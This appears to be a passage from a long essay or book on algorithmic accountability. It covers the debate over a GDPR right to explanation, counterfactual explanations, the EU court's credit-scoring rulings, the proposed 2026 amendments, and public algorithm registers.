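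Governments have paid for research on zero-knowledge proofs but have been slow to apply them to their own decisions. The US Defense Department funded a programme on proofs for highly sensitive information. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *Computational Integrity and Privacy* proposes a design that would let courts account for secret proceedings, and reports that it is efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary. No public body appears to have used zero-knowledge proofs to show people that it scored or selected them under a rule it had committed to.

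Legal scholars also paid the idea little attention. Bamberger and colleagues searched American legal scholarship and found only two works that discussed zero-knowledge proofs in any depth: *Accountable Algorithms* and a student's note about privileged documents in lawsuits. An agency that adopts such proofs also takes on an avoidable risk, since a failed proof is public evidence that it broke its own rule. Unless a law requires the proofs, the officials best placed to introduce them have little reason to do so.

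## The dispute over a right to explanation in European law

European law already required companies and governments that used computers to make decisions about people to tell them something about how the systems worked. The main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), became EU law in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. Between those dates, lawyers and computer scientists argued over whether it gave people a right to an explanation of such decisions. The Regulation mentions an explanation only once, in a passage that is not binding. The EU's highest court did not rule on the question until 2025.

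### What the Regulation provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the Regulation is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

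The word "solely" narrows Article 22. In Colorado, caseworkers finalised the benefits computer's recommendations, so a similar system in Europe might have fallen outside the article even if the caseworkers rarely disagreed with it. European regulators have said that a token human check does not exempt a decision from the article, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a check was token.

Three other articles cover what an organisation must tell people about its use of their data. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to notify people when it collects data from them, or within a month if it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 gives people a right of access, which they can use at any time by asking. For automated decisions, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing.

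The General Data Protection Regulation mentions an explanation only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered statements of purpose that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no rights by itself. Recital 71 says that the safeguards for automated decisions should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". An earlier draft from the European Parliament had put an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it only in the recital.

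### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

The scholars who disagreed about these provisions often meant different things by "explanation". The invented lender could explain its system in general by saying that it considers missed payments and years in the current job, gives missed payments more weight, and refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 30 percent. To explain one decision, it would tell the refused applicant that her two missed payments and three years in the job had produced an estimate of 38 percent. The lender can give the general explanation to everybody before it decides any application, but it can explain her refusal only to her and only after deciding.

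Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the dispute in 2016 with a short paper for machine learning researchers, *EU Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate the inputs to the predictions, so that someone could find out which features mattered most or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. They spent little time on the legal argument because they were more interested in what computer scientists would have to build.

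Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. In the Regulation they found only a right to be informed about how a system works in general. Their argument ran through the provisions in turn:

- Article 22 lists its safeguards and does not include an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is not binding, and the legislators had dropped the binding version.
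- Notices under Articles 13 and 14 come before any decision, so they cannot explain one.
- Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged consequences" looks forward, so it probably requires the same general information.

Data protection regulators from across the EU, who at the time issued joint guidance as the Article 29 Working Party, appeared to agree. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) cited their guidelines on the right of access, under which an organisation should provide information about the likely consequences of its processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". The regulators suggested naming the categories of data used and saying why they were relevant.

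Andrew Selbst (co-author of *Big Data's Disparate Impact*) and Julia Powles took the other side in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person affected, who usually has no technical training, and good enough for her to exercise her other rights. These include the right to contest a decision, which is hard to use without knowing the grounds for it.

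Selbst and Powles also argued that the line between systems and decisions was less firm than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had drawn it. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, a complete account of the program is enough to explain every decision it makes. The invented lender's applicant, for example, could put her own figures into the published formula and get 38 percent. But if the lender tells her only that it uses payment history and employment history, she has general information about the system and still cannot work out why it refused her.

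The drafting history and the timing of the notices under Articles 13 and 14 both favour the narrower reading. The timing argument is weaker for Article 15, because people usually request access after something has gone wrong, when there is a decision to explain. Neither side could show from the text how detailed the information had to be.

### Edwards and Veale's objection

Lilian Edwards, a law professor, and Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought the scholars were debating the wrong remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they agreed that a right to explanation had a shaky legal basis and a narrow scope, but doubted that it would help people much even if it existed. They compared it with privacy notices, which give people formal control over their data that hardly anyone has the time or knowledge to use. They called the belief that individual rights to information would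 fix algorithmic harms a "transparency fallacy".

Some harms also do not appear in any one person's case. ProPublica needed thousands of records to find that COMPAS made different errors about black and white defendants. A perfect explanation of a single defendant's score would not have revealed this.

Edwards and Veale saw more promise in parts of the Regulation that had received less attention. Organisations must assess the risks of some kinds of processing before they begin, and build data protection into their systems from the start. The Regulation also encourages certification by outside bodies. These measures do not depend on people who are already short of time and money, but they share a weakness with Pasquale's qualified transparency. The public has to trust the organisation and its regulator, because the Regulation does not require the organisation to publish its risk assessment.

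They did not reject explanations altogether. They thought an explanation built around one person's case was more likely to be useful than an account of the whole model, and researchers were already looking for ways to produce such explanations.

### How a counterfactual explanation works

The most influential proposal came from Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had both denied that the right existed, and the computer scientist Chris Russell. They argued that organisations could give people useful explanations without revealing how their models work. They proposed counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank tells a man that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have offered him one if his income had been £45,000.

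Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result. The invented lender could tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two. If she missed only one, she knows that an error in her record decided the case. If she missed two, she knows roughly what to do before applying again. She could discover the same thing by trying different histories in the interactive modelling that Citron and Pasquale proposed, but with this kind of explanation the lender does the search and shows her only the result.

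A computer finds a counterfactual by reversing the usual process of training. In training, the program holds the data fixed and searches for the weights that best fit them. Here it holds the weights fixed and searches for new data *x*′ that make the following cost small:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

In this formula, *x* is the person's real data, *f* is the model's output and *t* is the output that the person wanted. The first term is large if the output for the new data is far from *t*. The second, *d*, measures how far the new data are from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the program raises it until the search finds data whose output is close enough to *t*.

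For the refused applicant, the target *t* is 0.30, the highest estimate at which the lender still grants a loan. Her estimate is about 0.38, so leaving her data unchanged carries a penalty of 0.006 × λ. When λ is 1, that is far smaller than the penalty for any useful change, so the search leaves her data almost as they are. When λ is 1,000, the penalty for changing nothing is 6, and the search moves her estimate towards the cut-off.

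The distance has to make different kinds of data comparable, because one missed payment is not the same size of change as one year in a job. The paper divides the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ on it:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

To calculate the MAD, take the median, find how far each person is from it, and take the median of those differences. Suppose five borrowers have spent 1, 3, 4, 6 and 15 years in their jobs. The median is 4 years, the differences are 3, 1, 0, 2 and 11, and their median is 2. The borrower with 15 years hardly affects the result, which is one reason for using this measure. If the same borrowers have missed 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 payments, the MAD for missed payments is 1.

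Two single changes would have got the applicant her loan:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 1/1 = 1 |
| Seven years in the job instead of three | 4/2 = 2 |

The lender would therefore tell her about the missed payment. Adding up plain differences, instead of squaring them, also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to understand. (The formula needs an adjustment if more than half of the borrowers have the same value for a feature, because the MAD is then zero.)

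A search that treats every feature as a continuous number can return values that no real person could have. Its first result for this applicant would be 1.61 missed payments. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but their first search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then keeping whichever answer was closer to the student's real data.

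The network predicted grades on a scale where zero is average. The researchers used the program to work out what would have given each of five students an average prediction, and the next table shows its output.

| Student's race | Predicted grade | LSAT score | Data that would give an average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.17 | 39.0 | LSAT of 34.0 |
| White | 0.54 | 48.0 | LSAT of 32.4 |
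| Black | −0.77 | 28.0 | LSAT of 33.5, and white |
| Black | −0.83 | 28.5 | LSAT of 35.8, and white |
| White | −0.57 | 18.3 | LSAT of 34.9 |

The researchers chose these data because models trained on them are known to be biased against black students. The answers for the two black students exposed the bias without anyone having to examine the network's 941 weights.

### Many true answers

The counterfactuals for white students did not mention race, although the same network had judged them. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that does not is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that large-scale statistical analysis was probably better than any explanation of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

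A lender can also choose which counterfactual to give. Suppose the invented lender adds 0.4 to *s* for anyone who lives in a particular district, where most residents belong to a racial minority. A man there has missed one payment and has just started a new job, so *s* = −2 + 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.7. His estimated chance of default is 33 percent, and the lender refuses him. It can truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan if he had been in the job for two years (*s* = −0.9, or 29 percent). It can also truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan if he had lived outside the district (*s* = −1.1, or 25 percent). If the lender gives him only the first explanation, he won't learn from it that his address counted against him.

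Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more helpful than the closest one. They suggested choosing them according to the person's circumstances, including which facts she could realistically change. This improves the advice but does little to limit the lender's discretion, since somebody still has to choose the counterfactuals. A rule would deal with the man's case if it made the lender report every protected trait or close proxy that would have changed the result, but it would require agreement on which features are proxies.

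The choice of distance measure affects the answer even if the lender is honest. If borrowers' time in their jobs varied more, with a MAD of 5 instead of 2, four more years in the job would be a distance of only 0.8. One fewer missed payment would then no longer be the closest counterfactual for the refused woman, even though neither her circumstances nor the lender's rule had changed. The paper offered its measure as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each use.

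Counterfactuals are also less reliable as advice than as descriptions of a past decision. The method treats features as independent, but a man who changes jobs to earn £45,000 loses his length of service with his old employer, which the lender may also consider. Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan made a similar criticism in 2020, and added that the advice holds only if the model stays the same. The lender may replace the model while a borrower is still following the advice.

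The proposal was attractive in practice because companies had less reason to resist it. A single counterfactual reveals little about a secret formula, although a competitor who collected enough of them could work out the cut-off. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, including those outside Article 22, and presented this as going beyond what they thought the Regulation required.

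### When the law should demand an explanation

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, approached the question from American law. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, they asked when the law already makes people explain their decisions, and whether software could do the same. They defined a useful explanation as one that lets an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the result. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently.

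Explanations take time that people could spend on other things. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals ask this of new doctors and not of experienced ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues identified three conditions under which society usually considers the cost worthwhile:

1. The decision affects someone other than the person who made it. Investors who lose their own money owe nobody an explanation, but those who lose a client's money may.
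2. Knowing about an error would be of some use, for example in compensating the victim or improving later decisions.
3. There is some reason to think that an error has occurred or will occur. The decision-maker may have used suspect information, the result may be hard to account for, or the decision-maker may have an incentive to act badly.

The conditions are a matter of degree, so strong evidence of error can justify requiring an explanation even when the harm is small. American law also applies them unevenly. A manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone must pay regardless of its explanation. In most discrimination cases, the person complaining must first produce evidence of intentional bias. But in a few fields, including employment, housing and the selection of criminal juries, the decision-maker must explain itself if statistics show that a group is disproportionately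 disadvantaged.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that, for now, the law should hold AI systems to the same standard of explanation as people. They expected this to be technically feasible in most cases, though sometimes burdensome, and left open whether a different standard might suit AI later.

The third condition is hard to meet when scoring is secret. Someone who cannot see how a lender calculated her score may have no reason to suspect a mistake, and without a reason she would not get the explanation that might reveal an error. Her best hope under this approach is evidence about many people, like the evidence Sweeney and ProPublica gathered, but few applicants can produce that. The European right of access avoids this problem because people can use it without giving grounds for suspicion.

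The human standard may also be too low for software in one respect. The paper noted that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. A lender that has kept its model and the applicant's data can rerun the program with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer's judgement. The lender can therefore answer the second of the three questions more reliably than a person could. Explaining the internal workings of a large neural network is much harder and was the subject of a separate field of research.

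### The Court of Justice on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has since answered the main legal questions in two cases about credit. The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. In 2014, under an older law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret. A woman whom the EU court called OQ was later refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender a negative assessment of her. When she asked about the data behind the assessment, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which information it used or how much weight it gave each item.

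The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied a score, and the lender decided what to do with it. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost every case. If the score had not counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ, the loan applicant, any information about the logic behind it, and the lender could not have done so because it did not know the formula.

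The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, so a person does not have to object first. It left the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring qualified as an exception. It did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the rule to apply, and a company that uses a score as a minor factor can still argue that the rule does not cover its decisions.

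The second case began when a phone company refused a customer in Austria, known as CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK could not be relied on to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, but the agency objected that this information was a trade secret. CK won again in an Austrian court but still did not get a proper explanation, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act.

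The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The Court reasoned that people need this explanation to give their point of view and contest the decision, which was essentially Selbst and Powles's argument. The ruling went further than the regulators' guidelines, which had not required an explanation of a particular decision.

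An organisation cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people would not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. But the Court did not say which changes the organisation must report, so the invented lender could still give the man in the minority district the answer about his job and not the one about his address.

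The Court also held that companies cannot withhold information merely by claiming a trade secret. An organisation that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see. The Court found that an Austrian rule normally excluding access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the Regulation. In Houston, the judge had left the vendor's secrets protected and restricted how the school district could use the scores. The European approach lets companies keep selling the scores, but requires the authority or court to examine whether the secrecy is justified. The person affected still has to rely on that authority or court to assess anything that stays confidential.

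The right covers only decisions within Article 22, although the SCHUFA ruling widened that category. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a separate right to an explanation, including when a human makes the final decision.

### Proposed amendments in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The current article begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new one would instead state that organisations may take such decisions, but only in the three situations that are exceptions today. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

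The three situations would stay the same, so the change of form might matter less in practice than a new phrase about contracts. Under that phrase, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Someone refused a loan online can now argue that the lender did not need to automate the decision because a loan officer could have made it. The amendment would defeat that argument, but the borrower could still demand human intervention and contest the refusal.

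The member states resisted the new structure early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to have dropped it. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining a later compromise, confirmed that the text kept the existing prohibition and its limited exemptions. But the Council accepted much of what the Commission wanted on contracts. Under Recital 38 of its draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it.

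The right of access could also become harder to use. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A lender might argue that this covers an applicant who wants an explanation mainly to support a lawsuit over a refused loan. The Council's June draft would instead require the organisation to demonstrate an "abusive intention". Both versions would relax the duty to notify people when collecting data in some simple, low-risk situations, but not for organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22.

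The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Press coverage focused on other parts of the package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the governments had rejected a narrower definition of personal data, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) described the disputes over cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

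Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the Parliament has a position, which Rudl reported was due in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart two weeks before the Council's agreement. In March, the EU's heads of government had asked for a deal on all such packages by the end of 2026, and this one will miss that date. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 and the right of access keep their 2016 wording, and the two credit rulings determine what they mean.

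## How the six cases framed opacity and control

Europe's credit agencies defended their methods as trade secrets, as the American companies had done earlier. The six cases differ more in who wanted control and how they tried to get it than in why the systems were opaque.

| Case | Who held the secret | Source of the opacity | Who sought control | Remedy proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
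| Credit scores | FICO and the credit bureaus | Trade secrecy | Law professors, on behalf of borrowers | FTC inspection, licences, audit trails, interactive modelling | Formulas stayed secret; lenders still owe reasons for a refusal |
| Teacher ratings in Houston | SAS, the school district's contractor | Trade secrecy, which shut out the district too | Teachers and their union, in federal court | Access to code and data, or no dismissals over the score | A settlement that ended dismissals over unverifiable scores |
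| COMPAS | Northpointe | Trade secrecy, and no validation study for Wisconsin | A defendant, in state court; reporters | Disclosure of the formula; comparison of scores with later arrests | Written warnings to judges; the formula stayed secret |
| Google's ads | Google and the advertisers, each with a part | Trade secrecy, and complexity spread over several parties | Academic researchers | Experiments with searches and simulated users | Differences found, but not their cause |
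| US visa lottery | The State Department | No record that let outsiders repeat a draw | Computer scientists and lawyers, on behalf of applicants | Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | No known use by a public body |
| Right to explanation in Europe | Companies, including credit agencies such as SCHUFA | Trade secrecy and technical illiteracy | People refused credit, through regulators and courts | An explanation of the system or of the decision | A right to an explanation, which the EU's highest court confirmed in 2025 |

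### Secret, but mostly readable

In five of the six cases, a company kept its method as a trade secret. In the sixth, the visa lottery, the rule was public, but the program used new random numbers on every run, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. The last of Burrell's forms of opacity is complexity that even an expert with full access can't understand. It was decisive only in the case of Google's ads.

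Most of the other systems were probably simple enough for an expert to read. The lottery's rule fits into a few sentences. Northpointe did not publish the COMPAS formula, but rules with two or four variables predicted about as well, so any extra complexity added little accuracy. A credit score that adds up hundreds of weighted items would take a long time to read, but an FTC analyst could go through it item by item. The evidence that these systems were simple is indirect, because outsiders can't be sure how simple a formula is until they see it.

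Houston's teacher ratings fit the argument less well. A statistician could have followed the method, but the teachers needed to check their scores, which was harder. Each score depended on data about thousands of other teachers, and an expert with much more access than any teacher had could not reproduce the scores.

Missing records are a separate problem that Burrell's scheme does not cover. A court that can order a company to disclose its formula still cannot obtain a record that nobody made. Colorado's benefits system did not record which rules produced each decision, and Wisconsin adopted COMPAS without finding out how well it predicted there.

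### What 42 requests for records produced

In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, the American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much a determined outsider could learn about government prediction programs by asking. Every US state has an open-records law, which lets people request documents from public agencies. Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 requests to agencies in 23 states about six programs, including tools for pretrial release, child protection and policing. They wanted to know what policy choices each program contained and whether anyone had checked that it worked. They thought an agency could usually explain this without releasing any code.

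Only one of the agencies, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its program's formula, including the weights, and a detailed account of how the developers had built it. The county used the program to screen reports of child neglect and abuse. Some agencies withheld information, citing trade secrets or agreements with the program's owner. A bigger obstacle was that agencies often had no useful records, either because their staff had never written down what they wanted the program to achieve, or because the contractor had kept the documents and the contract did not require it to share them.

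If a public agency chose a figure like the invented lender's 30 percent cut-off without recording its reasons, a request for its documents would at best produce the number. Brauneis and Goodman concluded that agencies should record their aims and how they tested a program, that contractors should tell agencies how they developed it, and that courts should treat trade secrecy as a narrow exception.

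Stricter open-records laws would solve only part of the problem. Selin and Butcher (2024) compared how 248 state agencies responded to the same request. How much an agency disclosed depended partly on the strictness of its state's law, but also on the agency's function, policy mission and leadership.

### An ad system that nobody could see whole

The argument that disclosure would have made these systems readable does not hold for Google's ads. Suppose a coaching service bids $2 to show its ad to anyone, while a clothes shop bids $3 to reach women and $1 to reach men. In a simplified auction that ignores clicks and gives each space to the highest bidder, only men see the coaching ad.

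No single party's documents would explain the gap. The coaching service asked Google to treat men and women alike, and the shop had no interest in who saw job ads. Google's rule, "show the highest bid", does not mention sex. To see how the gap arose, an investigator would need both companies' bids, which Google would have. To determine whether someone had meant to discriminate, the investigator would also need the advertisers' reasons for their bids, which Google would not have.

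Part of the opacity was still ordinary secrecy. With access to the bid and click records, the AdFisher researchers could probably have found out why men saw more ads for well-paid jobs. Reading the code would not have told them. They would have had to analyse a large set of records from the right weeks, because the coaching ads had almost disappeared when they repeated the experiment two months later.

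### Control meant power over the operator

The scholars who wrote about these cases wanted institutions to have power over whoever ran a system. A court could stop Houston from dismissing teachers over a score. A regulator could inspect a credit bureau's code or refuse a licence. A notice that gave reasons would let a claimant appeal, and a failed proof would expose an official who had tampered with a draw. (Alignment researchers also write about control, but they mean keeping an AI system itself from acting against people's intentions.)

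These powers work only by pressing the operator to change the software or stop using it, which assumes that the operator can. Kroll and colleagues applied this reasoning even to machine-learning systems whose results are hard to predict or interpret. In a footnote, they wrote that choosing such a system over one that people can interpret and govern is itself a design decision. An agency that makes this choice can't excuse a bad decision by saying that nobody understands its software.

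Citron and Pasquale came closest to writing about control of the machine itself. They borrowed the military robot debate's distinction between robots that fire only on a human command, robots supervised by a person who can override them, and robots that select targets and fire without human involvement. Critics said that fully autonomous weapons created a "responsibility gap" between commanders and machines. Citron and Pasquale also expected that scoring software would eventually evaluate which of its own past adjustments had worked best and recommend new ones. They quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1966 that there was no inherent reason why a program could not improve itself. But the safeguard they drew from this was expert oversight by a human reviewer, provided by the firm running the system, who could respond to serious concerns about a score's fairness or accuracy.

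Power over the operator is weaker when the operator depends on someone else. The court in Houston could restrict the school district, but the district had only a contract with SAS, and SAS would not show it the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* therefore proposes that government agencies use their power as customers by considering a vendor's openness as well as its price and making contracts conditional on sharing data. This could have helped Houston before it signed with SAS. But it works only if an open vendor bids, and according to the Houston union's president there was none.

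With Google's ads, it was not even clear whom a court or regulator should hold responsible. Either Google or the coaching service could have caused men and women to see different ads, and an order against the wrong one would have changed nothing.

### Disclose, test, prove or explain

The scholars disagreed about how to discover that a system had gone wrong. Citron wanted vendors to publish their code, and she and Pasquale wanted at least a regulator to read it. Kroll and colleagues answered that disclosing source code was often neither necessary nor sufficient, and they considered black-box testing even less useful. Sandvig and colleagues also doubted that disclosure would reveal much about a modern platform, but concluded that researchers should test platforms from outside. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to explain decisions without opening the model. Edwards and Veale thought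 that explanations to individuals would do little to prevent harm.

Much of this disagreement came from having different failures in mind. The next table compares how well each remedy would reveal four of them.

| Failure | Disclosing the rule | Testing from outside | Proving compliance | Explaining the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code contradicts the law | Yes, if someone compares the two | Yes, if the law gives a correct answer for the case tested | No, unless someone has turned the law into an exact specification | Sometimes, if the reason given is itself unlawful |
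| An official changes the result for one person | No | Rarely | Yes | No, if the official invents a reason |
| The system makes more mistakes about one group | No, without data on outcomes | Yes, with data on outcomes | No | No |
| One person's record is wrong | No | No | Only if she can check the data committed for her | Yes, if the explanation mentions the wrong entry |

Most of the remedies can fail to reveal some mistakes, such as the typing error imagined earlier, which raised the invented lender's weight for missed payments from 0.9 to 1.9. A person who reads the published rule sees 1.9 but has no reason to think it wrong, unless the lender also releases its records of how it fitted the rule. A proof of compliance is still valid, because the lender committed to 1.9 and applied it to everyone. The applicant with two missed payments and three years in her job receives a counterfactual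 explanation that she would have got the loan with no missed payments. This is true of the faulty rule, but under the intended rule she would have got the loan even with one missed payment.

Outside testers with repayment data would have the best chance of noticing the error. The faulty rule estimates a 48 percent chance of default for people with one missed payment and a new job, but if the original rule was accurate, only about 25 percent of them default. The testers would not know that the cause was a typing error, but they could show that the estimates were far too high.

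Outside testing would rarely reveal favouritism. If an official gives one visa to a friend, the totals hardly change, and only a record fixed before the draw would expose the favour. The right remedy therefore depends on what people suspect. A lottery applicant who distrusts officials needs proof that the draw was honest. A defendant who thinks COMPAS is unfair to his race would need data about thousands of other people to check.

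Using all four remedies together would cover more failures, but they can interfere with one another. A company can use proofs to resist disclosure, and a lender that wants to protect its formula will keep its explanations short. Testers who want to measure errors usually need data that the operator controls, so they still have to ask for disclosure.

### Ten limits of transparency

The broadest criticism of disclosure came from Mike Ananny, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, and Kate Crawford, who had earlier proposed data due process with Jason Schultz. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, questioned the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They described ten limits of transparency:

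1. People who learn of a wrong may have no power to make anyone correct it.
2. Disclosure can harm people who need privacy.
3. An organisation can hide what matters by releasing too much.
4. The ideal suggests a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness.
5. It expects individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it.
6. Openness does not necessarily create trust.
7. Professionals can protect their own standing by controlling what outsiders see.
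8. Seeing a system is not the same as understanding it.
9. Some systems are too complex even for their builders to explain.
10. Systems change, so what a person sees today may not describe an earlier decision.

Ananny and Crawford proposed looking across a system instead of only inside it, by studying the software together with the people and institutions that use it. This approach suits Google's ads well, because the difference between the ads shown to men and women could have arisen from the combined choices of several companies. It also suits COMPAS, whose effect on a defendant depended on what a judge did with the score.

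Defenders of transparency have good replies to several of these points. Many of the limits are reasons not to rely on transparency alone, and Citron, for example, had not done so. Information is also more powerful when it comes with a legal right. The Houston teachers' due process claim survived because the district could not give them what they needed to challenge their scores, and the judge in *Chianne D.* ordered Florida to give families the facts they needed to check a Medicaid decision. Pasquale's qualified transparency addresses both the harm to privacy and the false choice, since it lets chosen reviewers see what the public cannot. An agency can deal with change over time by keeping every version of its software.

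The objection about complexity is weak against systems that an expert could have read. The point about trust may even favour disclosure, because someone who read Colorado's notes on more than nine hundred incorrect rules had good reason to trust the benefits system less.

The objection that transparency leaves the work to individuals is harder to answer. Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine it. The cases with the most evidence all had one. ProPublica's reporters could analyse thousands of court records, Houston's teachers had a union with lawyers and expert witnesses, and Citron spent more time on Colorado's notes than most benefit claimants could have spared. Most scoring systems do not attract that kind of attention, and publishing more documents will not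 necessarily change this.

### Public registers of algorithms

Governments have since begun to publish some of this information without waiting for requests. An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that a government uses, with facts about each one. Amsterdam and Helsinki published two of the earliest in September 2020, and a 2024 survey counted 69 active registers worldwide. The US federal inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. These lists are clearly a better way to answer the simplest question, whether a system exists, than sending 42 letters.

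Algorithm registers are much less complete than the numbers suggest, partly because officials decide what to include. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on European registers. The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers left out sensitive uses such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, and a 2024 study found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems, but those used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

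The legal definition of AI may also exclude the simple scoring rules that started the debate. In February 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines that gave logistic regression as an example of a non-AI method. A register that followed the guidelines could leave out a system like the invented lender's, even if it greatly affected people's lives.

Registers also include few fields that would help someone challenge a decision. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register listed a system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the American register had a field for how people could appeal, and only the American and Dutch registers had fields for risks. The American register was also the least complete, with an average of 55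 percent of its fields filled in. Argentina's entries were all complete, but they covered only five of the 23 topics in the comparison.

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, with 409 systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that 86 percent were for internal use. The entries described what the software could do and how it would save effort, but included little about the training and judgement of the officials who used it. They called the result "visibility without contestability".

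The American inventory is the most useful test because researchers can compare several years of it. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tracked systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. The inventory had no permanent identification numbers, so they had to match many entries by title and description. They found that blank answers became less common, but that an agency could avoid the most important questions by changing how it classified a system.

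In 2025, questions about testing, monitoring and appeals applied only to systems that agencies classed as "high-impact" and were already using. Of 272 systems that agencies had said in 2024 could affect people's rights or safety, 44 were no longer in the top category a year later. Agencies moved 28 of these to "not high-impact", which required no justification, and gave no reason for 18. The other 16 went into a middle category that required a written justification. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category.

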